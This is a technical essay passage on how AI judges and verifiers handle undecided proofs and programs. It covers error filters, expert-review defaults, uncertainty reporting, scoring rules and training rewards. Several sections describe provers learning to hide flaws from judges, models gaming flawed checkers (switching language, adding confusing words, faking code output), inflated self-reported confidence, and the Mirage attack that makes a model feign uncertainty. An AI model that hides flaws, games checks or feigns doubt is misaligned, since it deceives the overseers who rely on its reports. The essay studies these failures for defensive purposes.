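Because the score depends on the best-supported error, many weak objections cannot add up to a rejection. Nie and colleagues also trained a validator on 1,687 proposed errors. They treated every error proposed in a correct solution as insufficient reason to reject it. In flawed solutions, they kept a proposed error only if a model that could see the reference answer judged it substantial in at least three of five attempts.

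The table shows the share of flawed solutions that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, a model chosen for its weakness, to simulate problems beyond a judge's ability. The voting method collected 16 verdicts on each solution as a whole and rejected the solution if enough of them were negative.

| Benchmark | Flawed and correct solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
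|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 58 and 50 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (recent competitions) | 163 and 37 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 59 and 35 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer flawed solutions than voting did, and 57% fewer when it used the trained validator. If one research attempt in a hundred is correct, an expert would read about 68 solutions for each correct one after voting, 45 after OSVerify, and 40 after OSVerify with the trained validator. More votes on whole solutions would not bring voting level with OSVerify, since increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 brought no improvement on Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval.

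The 5% limit is imprecise because it allows the rejection of two correct solutions on Putnam100 and one on each of the other benchmarks. The researchers also chose these thresholds on the same solutions they used for testing. They ran one fairer test, in which they set the threshold using 100 other correct competition solutions. OSVerify then rejected a solution only when all 16 votes confirmed the same error. It rejected 2 of 50 correct solutions and 45 of 58 flawed ones. Voting could not reject anything under the same procedure, because at least two of the 100 correct solutions had received negative verdicts in all 16 votes.

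Nie and colleagues then used stronger models on current research. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main conclusions still held after corrections. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the error. The method, paired with a problem-solving agent, also helped prove three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a program that connects several areas of mathematics. Experts confirmed those proofs.

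These cases show that a filter can find errors worth an expert's attention, but not how many errors it misses or how many baseless objections it raises. The results in the 11 preprints were essentially right, and an operator who rejected the papers outright would have lost those results. A paper with a confirmed error should therefore often go back for repair.

### When reviews run out

In the original running example, 300 reviews were enough for all 300 undecided solutions. After the prover learns to hide its flaws, the judge is undecided on 600 solutions, of which 400 are flawed. If the operator sends a random 300 of these to experts who make no mistakes, the experts will clear about 100 correct solutions and reject about 200 flawed ones. The 300 unreviewed solutions will include about 200 flawed ones and 100 correct ones.

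| Default for the 300 unreviewed solutions | Correct solutions accepted in total | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 600 | 200 |
| Reject | 500 | 0 |

Expert reviews halve the damage under either default, but the judge still needs a default for the solutions that experts don't review. Rejecting those is better here, even if accepting a flawed solution does only as much damage as rejecting a correct one. If the prover submitted ten times as many solutions of the same kind, the experts could review only 5% of the undecided ones, and the judge would have to apply the default to the rest.

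The default also determines which cases experts should review first. If the judge will reject every case the experts don't reach, a review changes the outcome only when the solution is correct, so the experts should start with the solutions most likely to be correct. If the judge will accept those cases instead, the experts should start with the solutions most likely to be flawed. Either way, the judge must be able to rank the undecided cases, and a prover has reason to make that ranking useless.

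A filter can help the same number of reviews cover a larger share of the remaining solutions. At the rates OSVerify achieved on research problems without extra training, the 600 solutions would shrink to about 190 correct and 168 flawed, leaving only 58 without a review. But nobody wrote those benchmark solutions to get past OSVerify. If the prover had learned to hide all 400 flaws from the filter as well, 590 solutions would remain, and the 10 removed would all be correct.

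*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) varies the penalty for passing on a case with the experts' workload, so the judge should decide more cases itself when they are busy. This makes sense for ordinary traffic, but a flood of submissions would shift decisions back to the weaker judge. Giving each prover a separate allowance of expert time would at least stop one prover from using up the time meant for the others.

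### Experts who are unsure, and charges for flawed work

Experts make mistakes too. The specialists who labeled Hard2Verify had marked 42 of its 200 solutions as correct. Nie and colleagues re-examined those 42 and found that five were flawed, and another expert confirmed this. One of the five, about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, included the claim that every cut runs all the way across. One wide rectangle above two narrow ones disproves this, because the cut between the lower two stops at the upper one.

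Some experts will say they can't tell whether a solution is flawed, as may happen with an obfuscated argument or a proof that few people are qualified to read. If the judge accepts such solutions, the prover gains by writing solutions that experts can't resolve. So if accepting a flawed solution does much more damage than rejecting a correct one, the judge should reject these solutions or ask for clearer ones.

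Penalizing the prover for each review that finds a flaw would discourage it from wasting experts' time. Suppose the prover gets 10 points for an accepted solution and experts review half of the undecided solutions. Under default acceptance, a flawed solution earns 10 points if nobody reviews it, so the penalty has to exceed 10 points for the prover to lose points on average by submitting it. If experts review only 5%, the penalty has to exceed 190 points.

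Under default rejection, a much smaller penalty is enough. An unreviewed solution earns nothing, so a flawed one earns points only if an expert mistakenly clears it. If experts miss one flaw in ten, a penalty just above 1.1 points removes the expected gain, no matter how few solutions they review.

An honest prover that makes mistakes would incur the same charges. Under default rejection with accurate experts, a charge of 10 makes a solution worth submitting only if it is at least 50% likely to be correct. Even a charge of 1.1 discourages attempts with less than a 10% chance of being correct, which includes most attempts at famous open problems. The operator could waive the charge when a prover honestly warns that a solution is speculative, and send those solutions to a separate queue.

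Penalizing the prover only when an expert finds a specific flaw gives it another reason to make flaws impossible to locate. Under default acceptance, a solution with a flaw the expert cannot locate would earn the full 10 points at no risk. Penalizing every inconclusive review would remove this incentive, but it would also penalize honest provers whose correct work is hard to read.

### Protecting the choice of reviewer

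A router that decides who reviews a solution can itself be manipulated. Small changes to an input can make the router choose a less suitable reviewer or overload one reviewer, even if the reviewers are as good as before. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, designed a router that resists such changes. Their training method, SARD, rewards the router for choosing the reviewer with the lowest expected loss and penalizes it if small changes to an input can change its scores for the reviewers a lot.

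The guarantee concerns the system's worst-case loss, which is its loss when an attacker makes the most damaging change within that distance. Suppose the main model's loss is within ε₀ of the best possible, and the router's training loss is within ε₁ of its own minimum. The worst-case loss of the whole system is then at most

ε₀ + *k*ε₁

above the best that any such system could achieve, where *k* is a constant set by the type of training loss. This holds if the models are flexible enough to represent the best solution. It means that better training brings the router closer to the most robust choice available, but it puts no limit on the loss itself. If every possible router does badly under attack, so will this one.

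In a test on small photographs with simulated experts, a system with an ordinary router was right on 72.8% of unaltered images, but only 17.2% under a general attack and 13.4% under an attack that steered images to the weakest expert. SARD raised accuracy to 49.8% under the general attack and 64.8% under the steering attack, but lowered it to 67.0% on unaltered images. On two other tasks, predicting house prices and detecting objects, SARD had almost no effect on accuracy for unaltered inputs.

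This guarantee doesn't cover written solutions because it assumes that the attacker can change each input only slightly, and that the changes affect the router but not the reviewers' answers. A prover can rewrite an entire proof, and the reviewer then reads the same misleading text as the router.

Random selection gives a simpler guarantee. If the operator picks some cases at random after the prover has submitted them, nothing in a solution's text can change its chance of being picked. The draw should include solutions the judge confidently accepted, because escalation would never send those to an expert. For example, the operator could spend 50 of the 300 reviews on random picks from the 400 solutions the judge cleared. If 5% of those 400 were flawed, an accurate expert would have more than a 90% chance of finding at least one.

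## Reporting uncertainty instead of a verdict

Whoever takes over an undecided case needs to know what the judge has found. The judge can answer "don't know", give a probability, or list what it checked and what it did not. These reports are most useful when a wrong decision would have different consequences for different readers, or when readers can finish the checking themselves. They don't remove the need for a default, because someone still has to accept or reject the solution. The judge's owner can also fake uncertainty to turn away unwanted work.

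### Three things a judge can report

Suppose a program calculates doses for a hospital pump, and the judge has found no flaw in it. The judge can report that it doesn't know whether the program is correct, that there is a 67% chance it is, or that the program ran without an error on the records of 200 adult patients but the judge tested no records of children.

"Don't know" is the least informative of these, but it is more informative than a rejection. Under default rejection, the judge in the running example rejects 600 solutions, of which 300 have known flaws and 300 are undecided. A reader who sees only the rejections knows that one in three is a mistake, but not which ones. If the judge answers "don't know" on the undecided solutions, the reader can recheck only those 300, two in three of which are correct.

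A probability lets the reader rank solutions and weigh the risk against the consequences of an error, but it combines all the judge's doubts into one number. A 67% chance that a program is correct is too low for using it to control a hospital pump. But if all the doubt concerns children, a hospital that treats only adults could safely use the program, and only the judge's list of checks would show this.

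A list of checks also stays true when the prover changes. The 67% comes from past solutions, so it becomes wrong once the prover learns to hide its flaws, while "tested no records of children" remains true. The prover can still put its flaws where the judge doesn't look, unless the judge chooses its checks at random after the prover submits the solution. Models also sometimes make up their checks, as gpt-oss-20B did with its table of test cases, so the judge should attach evidence, such as the program's actual output.

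### The proof that twelve referees could not certify

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that combined a long text with three large bodies of computer code. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that a journal gave the proof to twelve referees, who worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit.

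Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the reviewers, reported that they were 99% certain the proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct but could not certify it. That probability was of limited use to the journal because most mathematicians already believed the conjecture and wanted a proof to remove the remaining doubt. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes a fuller account published with the proof in 2006. The reviewers had found every assertion they tested essentially correct. They had not checked every step, because the proof relied on many inequalities with little internal structure, which people find hard to check reliably.

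The referees were right about the theorem, but the proof contained errors. While rewriting it for a computer to check, Hales and colleagues found an incomplete argument in its hardest part and published a repair. By the end of the project, they had also corrected hundreds of small errors, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015).

Hales and colleagues completed the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. The proof was too large to run in one session, so the main session proved only that the conjecture is true if nearly a thousand inequalities hold and a certain list of graphs is complete. This conditional theorem is a good model for a judge reporting what it has and has not checked, because it states the missing parts exactly and a computer has verified that nothing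 else is missing. Separate sessions then proved the two conditions, and the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Hales and colleagues had formalized a rewritten version of the original proof, so they said they could not assert that the original was free of errors.

### A classifier that may answer "don't know"

Theorists have studied how a "don't know" answer affects soundness. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a classifier called Arthur must name the class of an image from a small piece of it. The piece may come from Merlin, a helpful prover who picks pieces that lead Arthur to the right class, or from Morgana, a hostile prover who picks pieces that lead him to the wrong one. Arthur cannot tell which of them picked the piece, and he may answer "Don't know!"

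Completeness is the chance that Arthur names the right class when Merlin picks. Soundness is the chance that Arthur does not name the wrong class when Morgana picks, so answering "don't know" counts toward soundness.

Suppose every image shows either a boat or an island, and all of them contain sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can agree that Merlin will show sea for a boat and sky for an island. Arthur then always gets the class right, although neither piece is evidence for it. Morgana can fool Arthur by showing him the sky from a picture of a boat, so he learns to answer "don't know" to sea and sky. Merlin then has to show part of the boat or the island.

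Letting Arthur answer "don't know" makes soundness easier because he no longer has to guess. If half the images are boats and Morgana shows him a patch of sea, any fixed guess is wrong for half of the images she could have taken the patch from, while "don't know" is never wrong.

An Arthur that always answered "don't know" would therefore be perfectly sound, but its completeness would be zero. The training loss discourages this by combining both goals:

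(1 − γ)*L*₁ + γ*L*₂.

Here *L*₁ is the negative logarithm of the probability Arthur gives to the right class on Merlin's piece. *L*₂ is the negative logarithm of the combined probability Arthur gives to the right class and "don't know" on Morgana's piece. If γ is 2/3, soundness has twice the weight of completeness. An Arthur that always gives 98% to "don't know" and 1% to each of two classes then has a loss of 1.54, nearly all of it from Merlin's pieces. An Arthur that gives 90% to the right class on Merlin's pieces, and 90% to "don't know" and 5% to each class on Morgana's, has a loss of 0.07.

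When tested on very small pieces of handwritten digits, Arthur still tended to give up on one of the two classes while continuing to recognize the other. Average completeness can hide this, so Wäldchen and colleagues' main guarantee uses the completeness for the worse class. A judge of proofs could similarly learn to identify flawed proofs but answer "don't know" to every correct one, in which case an operator who rejected undecided proofs would never accept any.

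When completeness and soundness are both high, Merlin's pieces are guaranteed to be real evidence of the class, but this guarantee depends on the data. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 pictures in two classes. One class has six pictures of a single fish and one picture of six fruits. The other has six pictures of a single fruit and one picture of all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so seeing one is not evidence for either class. Yet if Arthur takes any fish as a sign of the first class and any fruit as a sign of the second, the code fails on only two of the 14 pictures.

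The guarantee includes a factor for this kind of imbalance and another for how Morgana's skill compares with Merlin's. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) extend the game to more complex images by letting the provers choose recognizable concepts instead of pixels. They point out that neither factor can generally be estimated from data, so they measure completeness and soundness and treat the theory as motivation.

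### Rewarding honest probabilities

Under a proper scoring rule, a judge gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, so it has a reason to report honestly. The best-known example is the Brier score, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses to test language models. A judge that reports a probability *r* that a solution is correct receives a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the solution is correct and *r*² if it is flawed.

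Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that the solution is correct.

| Reported probability | Penalty if correct | Penalty if flawed | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the true chance is *p*, the expected penalty for reporting *r* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)², which is lowest when *r* equals *p*. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between the report and the outcome, the judge would do better to exaggerate. When the true chance is 70%, for example, reporting 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42, and reporting 100% only 0.30.

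Honest reporting removes the second term of the formula but not the first. Suppose a judge cannot tell apart the 300 undecided solutions in the running example and honestly reports a 67% chance that each is correct. Its average penalty is 0.222. A better-informed judge reports 95% for 200 of them, of which 190 are correct, and 10% for the other 100, of which 10 are correct. Its average penalty is 0.062. Both judges are calibrated, but a reader who requires more than 90% would accept 200 solutions from the better-informed judge, including 10 flawed ones, and none from the other.

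*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) expresses the Brier score as the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus the uncertainty in the cases themselves. Resolution measures how well the reports separate correct solutions from flawed ones, and it is zero for the ignorant judge. The score therefore rewards a judge for knowing more, but the judge must get that knowledge elsewhere, such as from training, a search or an expert.

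Low calibration error is weak evidence that a judge is useful. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, point out that a predictor that always reports the average success rate can have a calibration error of zero. Their own judge, calibrated on about 1,000 labeled answers, became overconfident on hard problems. On problems the prover had mostly failed before training, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were.

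A good overall score can hide errors too. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a model that estimates whether a source supports a claim. Its Brier score was 0.153, better than the 0.250 from always reporting 50%. But sources supported 29% of the claims to which it gave about a 5% chance. Recalibration could raise those 5% estimates, but it would not separate the supported claims in that group from the unsupported ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) makes the general point that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a model ranks its cases.

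The choice of scoring rule also affects what a model learns. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used five proper scoring rules, all of which reward honesty in theory, to train models to forecast real events. The model trained on the Brier score was best at separating events that happened from those that did not, while the one trained on a logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

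All of this assumes that the reporter gains nothing from acceptance. Suppose a prover rates its own solutions, a reader accepts anything rated at 90% or more, and acceptance is worth 0.1 on the Brier scale. If a solution has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 90% instead of 70% adds 0.04 to the expected penalty but gains 0.1. The prover does best to report 90% for every solution with a chance between about 58% and 90%. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that a scoring rule stops being strictly proper whenever the chance of approval depends on the reported confidence and the reporter gains from approval. One of their remedies is to separate the roles, so a judge with no stake in acceptance should supply the probability. Rewarding the judge for leaving few cases undecided would give it a similar reason to exaggerate.

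### Questioning the prover before reporting

A judge can learn more by asking the prover questions. *Trust but Verify*, from May 2026, calls its version prover-verifier deliberation and tests it on multiple-choice questions:

1. The prover picks an answer and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately.
2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it for a clear error, or challenges the claim that seems weakest.
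3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again.
4. If the verifier has neither accepted nor rejected the answer after 12 turns, the protocol rejects it.

The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The other answers could go to a stronger model or a person, though the researchers did not build that stage.

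The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder set of expert-level questions.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Share reported with high confidence | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
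| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

The last column is needed to interpret the one before it. The Gemini pair's high-confidence answers were about as accurate as the GPT-5.4 pair's, but more than 90% of the answers the Gemini pair held back were also correct. Its verifier therefore added little information beyond the prover's overall accuracy.

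A simpler method also did well. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 each question eight times and reported an answer only when all eight attempts agreed. This covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of the reported answers were correct. Deliberation covered slightly more questions and used about three model calls instead of eight, but it was less accurate. Forcing the verifier to make at least one challenge raised deliberation's accuracy to 89.9% but lowered its coverage to 65%, both below the results from asking eight times.

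The two methods caught different errors. Deliberation with a forced challenge withheld 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight attempts had agreed. Answers to 54% of the questions passed both tests, and 96.3% of those answers were correct. An operator who can run both methods should probably combine them.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the signal reversed for the two Claude models, so that answers reported with high confidence were less accurate than the rest. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. If so, Haiku accepted answers by default when it could think of no objection, although the protocol tells the verifier to accept only specific, checkable claims. The stronger pair did much better overall, but its signal also reversed on the 25 engineering questions, where 31% of the high-confidence answers and 56% of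 the others were correct.

The paper describes this collapse as a warning sign that doesn't require known answers. That seems wrong, because the researchers could compare the two groups' accuracy only by grading them. On a new type of problem, an operator would see the usual mixture of accepted and rejected answers and not know that acceptance had become a bad sign. Grading a sample of questions of similar difficulty would reveal the problem. The protocol also assumes that the prover defends its honest best answer, so these results don't show how well the protocol would work against a prover that had learned to satisfy the verifier.

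### The reader still has to decide

However good the report is, the hospital either installs the program or it doesn't. If the judge answers "don't know", someone at the hospital has to apply a default, perhaps without realizing it. In an automated system, the default may be a line of code that continues unless the judge answers "flawed", which turns every "don't know" into an acceptance. On this view, a report only moves the default from the judge to the reader. (Prover-estimator debate avoids the problem because its probabilities serve only to set rewards.)

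The best reply is that the same mistake can matter more to one reader than to another. Suppose a researcher looking for ideas loses 1 point for accepting a flawed solution and 2 for rejecting a correct one, while an engineer loses 9 points for accepting a flawed solution and 1 for rejecting a correct one. Both receive the 300 undecided solutions, which the judge cannot tell apart. By Chow's rule, the researcher should accept any solution with more than a 33% chance of being correct, and the engineer should require more than 90%.

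| What the judge does | Researcher's loss | Engineer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 300 | 100 | 900 |
| Rejects all 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Reports 67% for each | 100 | 200 |

No single verdict suits both readers, but the judge's report lets each make the better choice, even though the judge cannot tell whether the solution is flawed. This works only if the judge estimates its probabilities without considering what each reader could lose. If it lowered its estimate to protect the engineer, it would mislead the researcher. There is some evidence that models do not adjust their estimates in this way. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence did not fall as the penalty for wrong answers rose.

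The reply is much weaker when there is only one reader and the operator knows how bad each kind of error would be for that reader. The operator could then build the threshold into the judge, and a probability would help only if the reader had other information to combine it with. A list of the checks the judge did can still be useful, because the reader may be able to do the ones it didn't.

Both replies are useful only if the reader has the time and knowledge to use the report. An operator cannot count on having such a reader, so each report should also state what will happen if nobody responds. The pump program should stay uninstalled. A solution on a list of research ideas can stay there with its probability beside it.

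### Feigned uncertainty

The owner of an AI judge may prefer that it report uncertainty instead of an honest verdict. Suppose an online store uses its own AI judge to approve programs and rejects any for which the judge reports uncertainty. The store could make the judge do this for competitors' programs and keep them out without calling them flawed.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed this is feasible for ordinary classifiers. Their attack, Mirage, retrains a model to give all classes nearly equal probabilities on cases the owner has chosen, with the right class slightly higher. The model still ranks the right answer first, so accuracy tests don't reveal the change, but its confidence falls below the threshold for giving a verdict.

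In one experiment, the model predicted whether people would repay loans. The researchers targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements. The attack aimed to lower the model's confidence on these applicants to about 60%, although its predictions for them remained 94% accurate. A lender that abstained when confidence was below 70% could then send nearly all of them into a slow manual review and give the model's low confidence as the reason.

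The defense uses the fact that feigned doubt is badly calibrated, because the model is right much more often than its confidence implies. An auditor can look for this without seeing the model:

1. The auditor supplies test cases with known answers.
2. The owner commits to one model and runs it on these cases. A zero-knowledge proof, which can confirm the result of a calculation without revealing its secret inputs, shows that the reported confidence really comes from that model.
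3. The protocol groups the cases by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.
4. The model fails if the difference in any group exceeds a limit that the auditor has set.

In an image test where the attack targeted willow trees, overall accuracy stayed at 84%, but confidence and accuracy differed by 58 percentage points in the targeted confidence group. In the loan test, they differed by 11 points. A model that nobody has tampered with can also be badly calibrated, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but does not prove abuse.

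The audit took less than a second per case for small models that read tables. For a medium-sized image model, it took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. A language model with billions of parameters is hundreds of times larger, so auditing an AI judge this way would currently take a great deal of time and communication.

The test set also has to include enough cases of the kind the owner has targeted. When Rabanser and colleagues removed such cases, the attack became much harder to detect. An auditor of the online store would therefore need reliably labeled programs from many competitors.

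An owner could also make the judge unsure about competitors' programs by never training it on the kind they write. The judge's doubt would then be genuine rather than feigned and could be perfectly calibrated, so it would pass the audit. To detect the problem, the auditor would have to compare how often the judge leaves each company's correct programs undecided.

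## What reward an undecided solution should earn in training

A reader can act on a report that a solution has a 67% chance of being correct, but a training algorithm needs a reward. If the judge's verdicts train the prover, default acceptance gives every undecided solution a reward of 1, and default rejection gives it 0. The developer can also choose a fraction or leave the case out of training. Rewarding undecided solutions helps slightly until the prover starts to exploit the judge's doubt, and then it can ruin the training. Rejecting them is safer unless someone gains from the rejections, as a critic does.

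### The learning signal

In the most common training methods, the prover writes several solutions to each problem and the judge gives each one a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, then makes solutions above the average more likely and those below it less likely. How well the prover learns depends on how much more reward correct solutions get than flawed ones.

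Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, derive this difference from the judge's two error rates. A flawed solution earns a reward only through a false acceptance, so its average reward equals the false-acceptance rate. A correct solution earns a reward unless the judge falsely rejects it, so its average is 1 minus the false-rejection rate. The learning signal is the second average minus the first:

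1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate.

The signal is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and flawed solutions equally often. It is negative if the judge accepts flawed solutions more often than correct ones.

Suppose the 1,000 solutions in the running example are all attempts at one problem. Default acceptance accepts all 600 correct solutions and 100 of the 400 flawed ones, so the signal is 1 − 0.25 − 0 = 0.75. Default rejection accepts no flawed solutions but rejects 200 of the 600 correct ones, so the signal is about 0.67. If undecided solutions earn a reward of one half, correct solutions average 0.83 and flawed ones 0.125, a difference of 0.71.

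The prover then learns to hide the 300 flaws that the judge used to find, which leaves 200 correct and 400 flawed solutions undecided.

| Reward for an undecided solution | Signal before the prover adapts | Signal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default acceptance) | 0.75 | 0 |
| One half | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 0 (default rejection) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| None (left out of training) | 0.71 | 0 |

Rewarding undecided solutions strengthens the signal only if correct solutions are more likely than flawed ones to be undecided. At first, the judge is undecided on 33% of correct solutions and 25% of flawed ones, so a full reward adds 0.08 to the signal. Afterwards, it is undecided on 33% of correct solutions and all flawed ones, so a full reward subtracts 0.67. Accepting undecided solutions by default therefore risks losing the whole signal for a small gain.

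This condition differs from Chow's threshold, which depends on the damage that each error does. On a hard problem where 1% of attempts are correct, rewarding undecided solutions would strengthen the training signal even if only 5% of them were correct, because 5% is still higher than the rate among all attempts. Those solutions would be too unreliable to publish, but they could help in training if the prover could not learn to produce more of the flawed ones.

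### Half rewards and omitted cases

In this kind of training, leaving out an undecided solution has the same effect as giving it the average reward of the others in its group, because a solution with exactly the average reward pushes the prover in neither direction. Before the prover adapts, the 700 decided solutions earn 0.57 on average, and giving the undecided ones the same reward leads to the signal of 0.71 in the table. After the prover adapts, the only decided solutions are the 400 that the judge confirms. Leaving out the rest removes every flawed solution from training, so none is penalized. The remaining solutions all earn 1, so none is above the average and the prover learns nothing.

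If the developer instead trains the prover to imitate accepted solutions, leaving out undecided solutions has the same effect as rejecting them, because the prover imitates neither rejected nor omitted solutions.

Many algorithms also divide the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. After the prover adapts, every solution in the example earns either 1 or one half, and the division gives that gap the same effect as a gap between 1 and 0. A half reward then works as well as default rejection.

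The same division makes a half reward harmful on problems where the judge confirms no solution. Suppose the prover makes eight flawed attempts at a hard problem, and the judge finds flaws in six and is undecided on two. Under default rejection, all eight earn 0 and the prover learns nothing from them. With a half reward, the two undecided solutions score highest in the group, and after the division, training strengthens them exactly as much as if they had earned a full reward. The prover thus learns to hide flaws on problems it cannot solve. Leaving the two solutions out avoids this, because the other six all earn 0 and training strengthens none of them.

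The closest evidence on omitting cases comes from solutions cut off by a length limit. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving these out helped when the limit was short but not when it was long. They also describe training without known answers, which treated the model's most common answer as correct. Using a weak checking tool to give some votes more weight improved the results, but using it to discard votes hurt them. Neither experiment involved a judge that was undecided about a complete solution, so the case for or against omission rests mainly on the arithmetic.

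### How much random error training can tolerate

The formula weights the two errors equally, since a rise of ten percentage points in either error rate reduces the signal by 0.1. Yet many developers believe that false acceptances do more harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. They checked each program with tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

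| Signal | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of the signal mattered most. In Rad and colleagues' theory, a prover trained with any positive signal eventually becomes as good as one trained with a perfect judge, but more slowly. With a signal of zero it drifts, and with a negative signal it gets worse until it fails completely. The experiment's results fit the predictions for zero and negative signals, but the experiment was too short to test the prediction for positive ones.

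The two rows with a signal of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances cost 1.4 points more than false rejections, and the paper warns that they are especially dangerous. But the division by the standard deviation could explain the gap. At the start, about 87% of the model's programs were wrong. With 70% false rejections, only about 4% of all programs earned a reward, so the standard deviation was small and dividing by it magnified each reward. With 70% false acceptances, about 74% of the programs earned a reward, and the standard deviation was more than twice as large. If the model had started out right 90% of the time, the same formula would have favored false acceptances. (The paper also cites its theory of late training in support, but that theory predicts faster learning when there are no false rejections.)

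Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate considerable random error in the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests each program passed. In a randomly chosen share of the groups of programs, they reversed every test result, so the best programs looked like the worst. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the average validation score by less than 1 point from 89.0%, reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. With only 90 validation problems and a handful of training runs, the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

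The model can tolerate this because, when 20% of groups are reversed, four groups push it the right way for each one that pushes it exactly the wrong way. Errors that affect programs separately can do more damage at the same rate. When the researchers flipped 10% of the results independently for each program or each test, the best score fell from 90.0% to about 86%. When they reversed 10% of whole groups, it fell only to 89.1%. They had only two runs for each kind of independent flip.

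This study cannot show which error is worse or whether the two are equally harmful. When the researchers varied the two error rates separately, they again made one random choice for the whole group. If they turned every pass into a fail, all the programs earned the same reward and the model learned nothing from the group. The same happened if they turned every fail into a pass, so swapping the two error rates changed nothing. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to put avoiding false acceptances first, but its current version says the experiments do not establish any general preference.

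Tolerance for reward errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on competition mathematics when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

### Errors that a prover can learn to cause

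The prover can't exploit a random flip, because nothing it writes affects the flip. But a judge's doubt depends on the text of the solution, so the prover can learn which texts cause it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors of this kind with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They gave their checker the right answers but built in mistakes. One version rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned to do the sums, but later than usual.

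False acceptances had worse effects. Another version of the checker accepted anything that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the OLMo model began its answers with that word and mostly reasoned correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with an error-free checker.

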